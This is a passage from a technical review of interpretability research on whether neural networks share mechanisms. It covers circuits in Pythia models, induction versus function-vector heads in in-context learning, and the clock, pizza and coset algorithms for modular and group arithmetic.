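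The level of detail made an even larger difference. In circuits built from individual neurons instead of whole components, the overlap between tasks was at most 0.19 in every model, except for a pair of tasks from ARC, a collection of school science questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. Two tasks can therefore use the same components but different neurons inside them, so a circuit of whole components would be too coarse to show what is specific to each task.

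*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared tasks both by counting the components their circuits share and by running one task's circuit on another task. Closely related tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, had circuits that overlapped heavily. But a circuit for naming the category a thing belongs to also shared many components with these, and it was moderately faithful even on subject–verb agreement. Hanna and colleagues point out that this circuit was much larger than the others, so it probably worked on more tasks because it left more of the model intact.

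The intervention on the inhibition heads is more convincing than either measure. It confirmed a prediction, based on the indirect object circuit, about how particular heads would respond in the coloured-objects task. That prediction could have failed even if the two tasks had shared all their heads.

### The algorithm across training and model size

Tigges and colleagues tested whether circuits persist as a model trains and recur in models of other sizes. They used the Pythia family, whose models were trained on the same data and have public checkpoints throughout about 300 billion tokens of training. The study's tests covered different ranges of models, so its findings are easy to overstate.

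| Test | Pythia models |
|---|---|
| Performance on four tasks during training | 70M to 12B |
| Search for circuits | 70M to 2.8B |
| Check of the indirect object algorithm | 160M to 2.8B |

The smallest model never learned the indirect object task, and the circuit search required too much compute to run on the 6.9B and 12B models. The 12B model learned the task more slowly than the mid-sized models, at about the pace of the 160M model, but ended training with about the same performance as most of the smaller models. This similar performance is not evidence that it uses the same circuit, since any mechanism that solves the task would give the same result.

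To check the algorithm, Tigges and colleagues reverse-engineered the circuit in the 160M model at the end of training and measured how much of the behaviour each step explained. For example, they disrupted the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers and measured the fall in the logit difference. They then divided this by the fall when they disrupted the signals from all earlier heads to the name movers. With hypothetical falls of 1.4 and 2.0, the score would be 70%.

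The scores were generally above 50% in all the models tested, and stayed fairly steady once each circuit had formed. They were above 70% for the last step, in which name movers and copy suppression heads produce the answer. Copy suppression heads make the model less likely to predict words that have already appeared, and include the heads that Wang and colleagues called negative name movers.

Individual heads gained and lost their roles during training. In the 160M model, a head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads compensated, and the model's performance held up. The model still had name movers, but a claim that this particular head was one would have become false partway through training.

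In Trott's terms, the models matched in function and, to some extent, in how their types of head connect. They also matched in development, because name movers appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size where the model learned the task.

The circuits also differed between models. The 160M model's circuit did not use duplicate token heads, but the larger models' circuits did. Copy suppression heads helped the Pythia models by lowering the score of the wrong name, as the negative mover does in GPT-2 medium, but they hurt performance in GPT-2 small. The number of components in the indirect object circuit tended to increase with model size (correlation 0.72).

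This is the best evidence here that the algorithm recurs across sizes, because a model that solved the task in another way would have scored low. But a score just above 50% means that other parts of the model account for almost half of the measured effect. Tigges and colleagues counted only heads that fitted a known type, so we can't tell from the scores what those other parts do.

They also used just 70 prompts, all from Wang and colleagues' generator. Each of these prompts repeats only one name, so the test can't show how the Pythia models choose between two repeated names. The three-step algorithm could score well at every model size and still fail on DoubleIO prompts, as it did in GPT-2 small.

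Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks simple enough for small models, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. They also studied only one model family, whose members share an architecture and training data, so their results can't show whether the circuit would be as consistent in another developer's models, such as Alibaba's Qwen.

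## Induction heads and in-context learning from small to large models

The indirect object circuit includes previous token heads and induction heads, which together also let a model repeat a sequence from earlier in its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) argued that, in transformers of any size, induction heads might be the main source of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Later work supports the paper's claim that induction heads exist in models of all sizes much better than its claim that they cause most in-context learning.

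### How induction heads work

Take the sequence "blue kettle green mug blue", and treat each word as one token. If the pattern repeats, the next word is "kettle". Two heads in different layers can produce this answer:

1. At "kettle", a previous token head attends to "blue" and adds a record to the residual stream that the preceding word was "blue".
2. At the second "blue", an induction head in a later layer compares the current word with these records. The record at "kettle" matches, so the head attends to "kettle".
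3. The induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the logit for "kettle".

The induction head needs the earlier head because nothing in the word "kettle" indicates that "blue" came before it, so an ordinary one-layer transformer can't form induction heads. The rule works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Random tokens ensure that the model isn't reciting a familiar phrase. For $s$ random tokens followed by the first $s-1$ of them again, one common version of the prefix-matching score is

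$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

where $A_{j,k}$ is the weight that the head gives to position $k$ when the model processes position $j$. A score of 1 means that all the head's attention goes to the token that induction would copy.

Heads that fit this definition can work differently inside. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different method in GPT-2. An earlier head finds the previous "blue" and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. In Trott's terms, such heads have the same function but connect differently to other parts of the model.

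The claim that induction heads exist has held up well when they are defined by function. Olsson and colleagues found them in every standard model they trained with more than one layer, up to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Tom Lieberum found probable induction heads in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, which came from another developer. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found heads with high prefix-matching scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B.

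The simple rule also describes fairly well what the heads do, at least in small models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with an idealised version of the rule. This recovered about 65% of the performance the model lost when he ablated the head. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

### Two measures of in-context learning

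Whether induction heads cause most in-context learning depends on how researchers measure that learning. Most use few-shot accuracy. They give the model some examples of a task in a prompt, such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", and check whether it answers "slow".

Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much better a model predicts ordinary text when it has more of the text to go on. A model's loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Write $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ for the average loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The token-loss difference is

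$$L_{50} - L_{500}$$

In their models it settled at about 0.4, so the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. They preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and they assumed that loss in general correlates with few-shot performance.

### The evidence from small and large models

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence by type of model. The small models had one to six layers.

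| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The strong grades are based mainly on ablation. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Ablations are easy to interpret there because the logits are roughly a sum of contributions from separate heads. In a model with MLPs, removing a head can also disrupt an MLP that relies on its output, so the measured effect may overstate or understate the head's own role. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their large models, partly because the compute needed for a full set of ablations grows faster than model size.

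"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents evidence about timing for models of every size it studied. The token-loss difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. This timing suggests a link, but the large models had only about 15 checkpoints each, so the two events could appear simultaneous even if they were not. Another possibility is that models learn at this point to combine heads from different layers. That would allow induction heads to form, but also other mechanisms that might account for much of the in-context learning.

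To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. A one-layer model then developed in-context learning, which it had barely shown before, and a two-layer model developed it earlier. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump in small models, but a large model may have other ways to produce it.

Olsson and colleagues also gave examples of induction heads in large models that do more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the corresponding word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right category. They proposed that such heads use a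 fuzzy version of the rule, matching similar items instead of identical ones. These few examples make the proposal plausible but do not show how much in-context learning works this way.

### Extrapolating to large models

Their last argument extends the causal finding from small models to large ones. It has three premises:

1. In small models, especially those without MLPs, induction heads cause most in-context learning.
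2. Large models look the same on every measure available at both scales. They form induction heads, go through the same abrupt change and end with about the same token-loss difference, and their predictions change along similar paths during training.
3. If the mechanism changed at some size, at least one of these measures would probably show it.

The simplest explanation is then that large models use the same mechanism as small ones. Olsson and colleagues classed this as an argument by analogy and warned that large models often behave very differently from small ones. They thought the most compelling alternative was that larger models, which have more heads, also form other mechanisms that need several layers. Above some size, these could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

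The third premise is the weakest. Dehejia and colleagues found that adjusting for mothers' recorded characteristics was not enough to predict an effect in another country, and matching measurements on two networks may be just as poor a guide to what causes their behaviour. The token-loss difference is also a strange measure for detecting changes with model size, because it was nearly the same in a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones in the first ten tokens, which the token-loss difference leaves out because it starts at token 50.

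### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later ran ablations in larger models for *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, comparing induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models, four were versions of GPT-2 and one was Llama 2.

Two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, had already found that a model compresses the task in a few-shot prompt into a vector, which researchers can extract and reuse. Todd's group called it a function vector and traced it to particular attention heads. To find these heads, the group shuffled the answers in the examples, as in "hot: small, big: cold, fast:", so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct antonym prompts. The more this raised the probability of the answer "slow", the higher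 the head's function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to score attention heads and 19 others to test the effect of ablating them. They classed the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores.

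This correlation makes simple ablations misleading. Suppose a hypothetical model has a few-shot accuracy of 60%, and ablating its ten strongest induction heads cuts this to 40%. If two of the ten also carry function vectors, ablating only the other eight might leave accuracy at 58%. Most of the apparent effect of induction would then come from the two heads that also carry function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations with exclusion. When they ablated induction heads they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and when they ablated function-vector heads they spared the top 2% of induction heads. The results depended on the outcome:

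| Heads ablated, with exclusion | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | About the same effect as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect than function-vector heads in models above 345 million |
| Function-vector | Large fall, and a wider gap from induction heads in larger models | Smaller effect than induction heads in models above 345 million |

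The few-shot comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them by their causal effect on few-shot tasks but chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing reduces this advantage, though both sets consist of similar short prompts. Even so, if induction heads caused most few-shot learning, it would be hard to explain why ablating them does no more damage than ablating random heads.

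### Why the findings conflict

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their conclusion differs from earlier ones. Earlier studies often measured a different outcome, didn't separate the two types of head, and in some cases looked only at small models. Yin and Steinhardt consider the difference in outcome the most important reason.

A later replication helps to explain why it matters so much. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained a standard 3-billion-parameter model and measured how ablation affected its loss at each position in a text. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did roughly constant damage, while the damage from removing induction heads grew with position. Invented figures show what this does to the token-loss difference:

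| Heads ablated | Rise in loss at token 50 | Rise in loss at token 500 | Fall in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Induction | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

In this example, function-vector heads matter more at both positions, but subtracting one loss from the other cancels nearly all of their effect. Olsson and colleagues had noticed a related oddity, which was that ablating most other heads appeared to improve in-context learning.

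The findings conflict partly because few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference are different outcomes, so the conflict does not simply show that a small-model finding failed to scale. In Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads for token-loss difference, the outcome Olsson and colleagues chose. However, the gap between the two types of head narrowed as models grew, and the result does not show that induction heads cause most of the token-loss difference at those sizes.

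Model size seems to affect the few-shot result. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on accuracy, so anyone who extrapolated from it would have overestimated the role of induction heads in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that this is evidence against strong versions of universality. But heads in the 70-million-parameter model had very low function-vector scores, which suggests that the function-vector mechanism had hardly formed. Above that size the scores showed no clear trend, so the widening gap between the effects of the two types of head still needs an explanation.

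The replication also found that architecture changed the size of the ablation effects, but not which type of head mattered more for each outcome. Kapl and colleagues compared their standard model with a grown model, whose layers were duplicated during training, and a looped model, which ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while ablating induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. When the researchers ablated a larger share of heads, ablating induction heads harmed both outcomes more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one.

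### Evidence that induction heads matter for few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Yin and Steinhardt. They asked models to label sequences of letters or pairs of words as "Foo" or "Bar". In the repetition task, for example, "Q A Q A" is Foo because two letters alternate, while a random sequence is Bar. They then ablated the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, or random heads from the same layers. These are some of the accuracies with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would give 50%:

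| Model and task | No ablation | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |

Induction heads also mattered for more ordinary tasks. When Llama-3-8B judged whether a sentence was subjective, ablating the 1% of its heads with the highest induction scores removed 64% of the benefit it got from examples in the prompt, compared with 12% for random heads.

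These effects are large, and they appear in bigger models than most that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that score highly on both measures, since Crosbie and Shutova didn't control for function-vector scores. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because neither study measured how much the two types of head overlap in Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B.

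In a more precise test, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but blocked their attention to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. On the repetition task in Llama-3-8B, blocking this attention in 1% of heads cut accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as low as full ablation did. The heads' contribution evidently depends on attending to earlier labels. But a function-vector head may also have to attend to the labels to identify the task, so this test doesn't distinguish the two mechanisms either.

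The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Every answer in the Foo and Bar letter tasks already appears in the prompt, so copying can help, whereas many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require a word that isn't in the prompt. However, results on the letter tasks are not entirely consistent. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating three induction heads improved performance on tasks of this kind, although Llama-3.1-8B broke down easily under such ablations.

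Other work suggests that the usual test for induction heads is too narrow, since it only detects heads that match identical tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning instead of its exact tokens. Patching these heads from one translation prompt into another changed the meaning of the output word, while patching function-vector heads could change its language. Translation needs both types, so ablating either lowers accuracy. These results support the idea of fuzzy matching. They also mean that even if an experiment shows ordinary induction heads are unimportant for few-shot learning, related mechanisms may still contribute.

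*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that combine features of both types. On prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3", these heads are connected much like induction heads, but they pass on the instruction to add one instead of a word to copy. The study found signs of the same mechanism in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. The circuit can also involve more than two heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), induction heads learned complex sequences less well when the researchers disabled a separate group of heads that track context.

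### Training a model without a reward for copying

Ablation shows which heads a finished model relies on, but induction heads might also matter earlier in training, as a step towards other mechanisms. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which later fell. They saw no heads change in the other direction, and suggested that induction might help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

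Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. In one, a token didn't count towards the loss if it and the token before it had appeared together earlier in the text. This excluded 31.7% of tokens and removed most of the reward for copying. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the modified model. The modified model was also 66% less accurate at repeating random tokens. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying over the first 5,000 steps, so the result was not simply due to fewer tokens counting towards the loss.

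The modified model could still learn from examples. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, its average accuracy was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that contained the right answer, the modified model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed and mattered for these tasks. The token-loss difference was misleading. It got worse over training in the modified model, but when they calculated it only at positions that copying couldn't predict, the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

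These results make it unlikely that few-shot learning depends on the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads. They don't show that few-shot learning can develop without any induction heads, because some prefix matching remained. The main comparison used one training run per condition, though there was a similar result at 2.8 billion parameters. Both models also had low accuracy on many of the tasks, and larger models may learn harder few-shot tasks differently.

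## Modular addition in toy networks and arithmetic in language models

Few-shot learning covers many tasks, so it is hard to tell whether two models do it in the same way. Modular addition is easier to compare across models because researchers can train a tiny network on that task alone, check every possible input, work out the whole algorithm, and then repeat this with other seeds and architectures. Many of these networks share a general approach but differ in the details, and parts of that approach also appear when language models do arithmetic.

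### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo $p$ works like adding hours on a clock with $p$ hours, where a total of $p$ or more wraps round to the start. For example, 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

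The network adds by turning numbers into angles:

1. It places each number $n$ on a circle at the angle $wn$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is a frequency. It stores the position as a cosine and a sine.
2. The attention heads and MLP combine the two positions with the identities $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and $\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$.
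3. For each possible answer $c$, the network computes the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies.

Here are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
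| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.38. Adding frequency 2 increases the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that do well at one frequency do badly at the other.

The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of these frequencies from the logits made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. The researchers could run every pair of numbers, so this evidence leaves no uncertainty about untested inputs, unlike the evidence for the indirect object circuit.

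They then trained four more networks with the same design but new seeds. All four used the same algorithm, with these frequencies:

| Network | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No two of the five networks share more than one frequency, so removing the main network's frequencies from another network would disturb at most one that it uses. All five had memorised their training pairs after about 1,400 passes, but they developed the general algorithm at different times.

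### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the clock and found a different one, the pizza, in networks that also place numbers on a circle. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For example, 0 + 2 and 5 + 4 both equal 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, the midpoint of 0 and 2 lies at an angle of about 51 degrees from the centre, and the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies directly opposite, at about 231 degrees. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

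The clock algorithm has to multiply the two inputs' positions together, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm only needs averages and absolute values, and an MLP can easily compute absolute values with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. Its score is roughly

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

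The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. At frequency 1, the first factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 modulo 7 but only 0.22 for 5 + 1. At frequency 2, it is 0.90 for 5 + 1, so a network that uses both frequencies can still answer reliably.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. They trained two networks to add modulo 59, a standard transformer and one with fixed attention weights. In the network with fixed attention, the logit for the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs. When they kept only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors occurred at particular differences, as expected from the pizza algorithm. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the remaining logits,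 and the clock formula explained about 75%. The standard transformer's errors did not follow this pattern.

They then trained networks between these two extremes by mixing fixed and learned attention in varying proportions. Among networks with circular embeddings, the algorithm switched sharply from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched, probably because extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention. Some networks may have combined the two algorithms. All the networks had perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, so nobody could have identified the algorithm from their answers alone.

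Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks placed numbers on circles, as did 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. The rest arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how they added. These percentages depend on a strict definition of a circle and on which designs the researchers trained, so they can't be generalised to all neural networks. But they do show that small transformers learn algorithms for this task other than the one in Nanda and colleagues' paper.

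Some of the usual evidence for the clock algorithm would not rule out the pizza algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) built artificial logits from each algorithm and found that the formulas for either one explained 81% of the variance in the other. It therefore applied two sharper tests to networks that had learned addition modulo 31 under several learning rules. Adding pizza terms to the clock formula hardly improved the fit, and the logit for the right answer barely depended on the difference between the inputs. So these networks did not use the pizza algorithm, whichever rule trained them.

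### Strong and weak universality

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the question from one task to a family of tasks, each of which is to combine two elements of a group. A group is a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them, a "do nothing" element, and a way to undo each element. Addition modulo $p$ is one example. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, called $S_5$, where combining two shuffles means doing one and then the other, and the order usually matters.

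A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations, and each frequency gives a separate representation. $S_5$ has a small set of basic representations. One, called sign, assigns +1 to a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 to a shuffle made of an odd number. Another, called standard, uses 4-by-4 matrices.

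Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiply them, and score each possible answer $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the representation and tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. With rotation matrices it becomes $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is twice the clock's score, so the clock is a special case.

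Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. They concluded that every network used this algorithm but that the representations varied. In a further 50 networks trained on $S_5$, most learned the sign and standard representations, some learned others, and none learned the largest one on the list. The number of representations each network learned also varied. They had expected networks to favour representations with smaller matrices, but networks often learned larger ones.

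They used these results to separate two versions of the universality hypothesis:

- **Strong universality:** all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits.
- **Weak universality:** models share underlying principles, but each one implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

The results support weak universality and count against strong universality. Weak universality is still useful for group tasks because mathematicians already know every basic representation of these groups. A researcher can go through the list and check which ones a new network uses, but nobody has a comparable list for language.

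Later theoretical work tries to explain the variation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) argues that a two-layer network's random starting parameters determine which frequencies it adopts. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a neuron trained alone need not settle on a single frequency. This limits what a general theory can claim, though a one-neuron network is far smaller than any discussed above.

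### The dispute over group operations

Weak universality depends on having identified the shared algorithm correctly. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied Chughtai and colleagues' setup for permutations of five and six elements but came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

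They argue instead that neurons check simple facts about where cards go. A neuron might check whether two shuffles in a row move the card in position 5 to position 1. It assigns a number to the first shuffle according to where that shuffle sends position 5, and another to the second shuffle according to which position it sends to position 1:

| Position in between | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
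| Number for the first shuffle | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for the second shuffle | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

Suppose the first shuffle moves the card from position 5 to position 2, and the second moves the card in position 2 to position 1. The total is −2 + 2 = 0. It is zero only when these two middle positions match, so zero means that the card ends up in position 1. Five cards give 25 facts of this kind, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, and together they identify the combined shuffle. The shuffles for which a given fact is true form a coset, so Stander and colleagues call the mechanism a coset circuit.

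Across 128 networks trained on the permutation group $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$, more than 99% of the neurons produced values that clustered by coset. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks.

The most informative test replaced ReLU with an absolute value. In the example, a second shuffle that moves position 4 to position 1 gives a total of −2 − 2 = −4. ReLU turns that into zero, which looks like a match, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. An absolute value would turn −4 into 4 and reveal the mismatch without the other neuron. If the coset account is right, the change should help networks trained without it. Mean accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which nothing in the matrix account predicts.

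Stander and colleagues also argue that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits both accounts. The number of cosets that two shuffles share correlates with the trace formula, so the logits can match the formula even if the network never multiplies matrices. Removing the relevant parts of the network damages it under either account.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had found part of the mechanism. The representation matrices describe the networks, but mainly through their effect on a small set of vectors. In the standard representation of $S_5$, each matrix just rearranges five evenly spaced vectors. A neuron projects these vectors onto one direction, so it can produce only five values. These values can serve as the five numbers in the card example. The network can therefore use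 the structure of a representation without multiplying any matrices.

Wu and colleagues tested this account more strictly than earlier work had. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and calculates a minimum accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Checking all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so the program is useful only if the explanation makes it faster. It ran three times as fast as the full check and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the $S_5$ networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be incomplete, or it may be right but the method too imprecise to prove it.

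This dispute was about tiny networks with a known task and a complete set of inputs, and both sides had good ablation results. It is a reason to be cautious when two language models appear to share an algorithm, because the shared description may fit both models' outputs and still be wrong about how either one works.

### What "universal" means at each level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by McCracken and colleagues, gives a still broader description that covers both the clock and the pizza. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders on division by 3 and 5 determine its remainder on division by 15. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5.

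A prime such as 113 can't be split up in this way, but waves of different frequencies can do something similar. In the scores for 5 + 4 above, frequency 1 gives positive scores to answers 1, 2 and 3, while frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. They propose that networks find the answer by intersecting a few of them, and that the number of sets grows only with the logarithm of $p$. They report that this describes all the architectures they tested. On this view, the clock and the pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm.

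The word "universal" means something different at each of these levels:

| Claim about networks that add modulo $p$ | Evidence across networks | What it helps a researcher predict |
|---|---|---|
| They use the same frequencies | False even for new seeds of one design | Which frequencies to remove to break a network |
| They use the clock | Depends on attention and width | Whether errors depend on the difference between the inputs |
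| They place numbers on circles | True of about a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks | Which structures to look for in the embeddings |
| They intersect approximate cosets | McCracken and colleagues report it for all the architectures they tested | Roughly how many frequencies a network needs |

As the description becomes more abstract, it covers more networks but says less about any one of them.

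A very abstract claim could also be true of every possible solution, which would make it uninformative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, notes that any function on the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ can be written as a sum of waves. Finding waves in a network is therefore weak evidence unless a few of them account for almost all of what the network computes. The approximate-coset claim is not true of every solution, because a network that has merely memorised its training pairs has no such compact structure. Nanda and colleagues' networks memorised in this way before they generalised.

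Recent experiments suggest that this compact structure also appears outside the original setup. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trained small models on modular addition and subtraction in artificial languages. In each model, five Fourier components (waves at particular frequencies) were necessary and sufficient to preserve performance. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) used an image generator that takes pictures of two numbers and has to draw their sum. Its attention layers contained separate waves for each number, and its MLP layers contained the products of those waves, which are the terms used in the trigonometric identities.

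### Arithmetic in language models

A language model usually adds ordinary numbers, so it must get the size of the answer right as well as the remainder. A toy network trained on addition modulo 113 does not need to represent size, because 112 and 0 are adjacent in that arithmetic.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), by Zhou and colleagues, reports that language models represent numbers with periodic features, or waves, and that these features affect their answers. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors that reviews this work, MLP layers use slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, and attention layers use fast waves for modular arithmetic. For 36 + 59, a slow wave could indicate that the answer is in the nineties, and a wave that repeats every ten numbers could indicate that it ends in 5.

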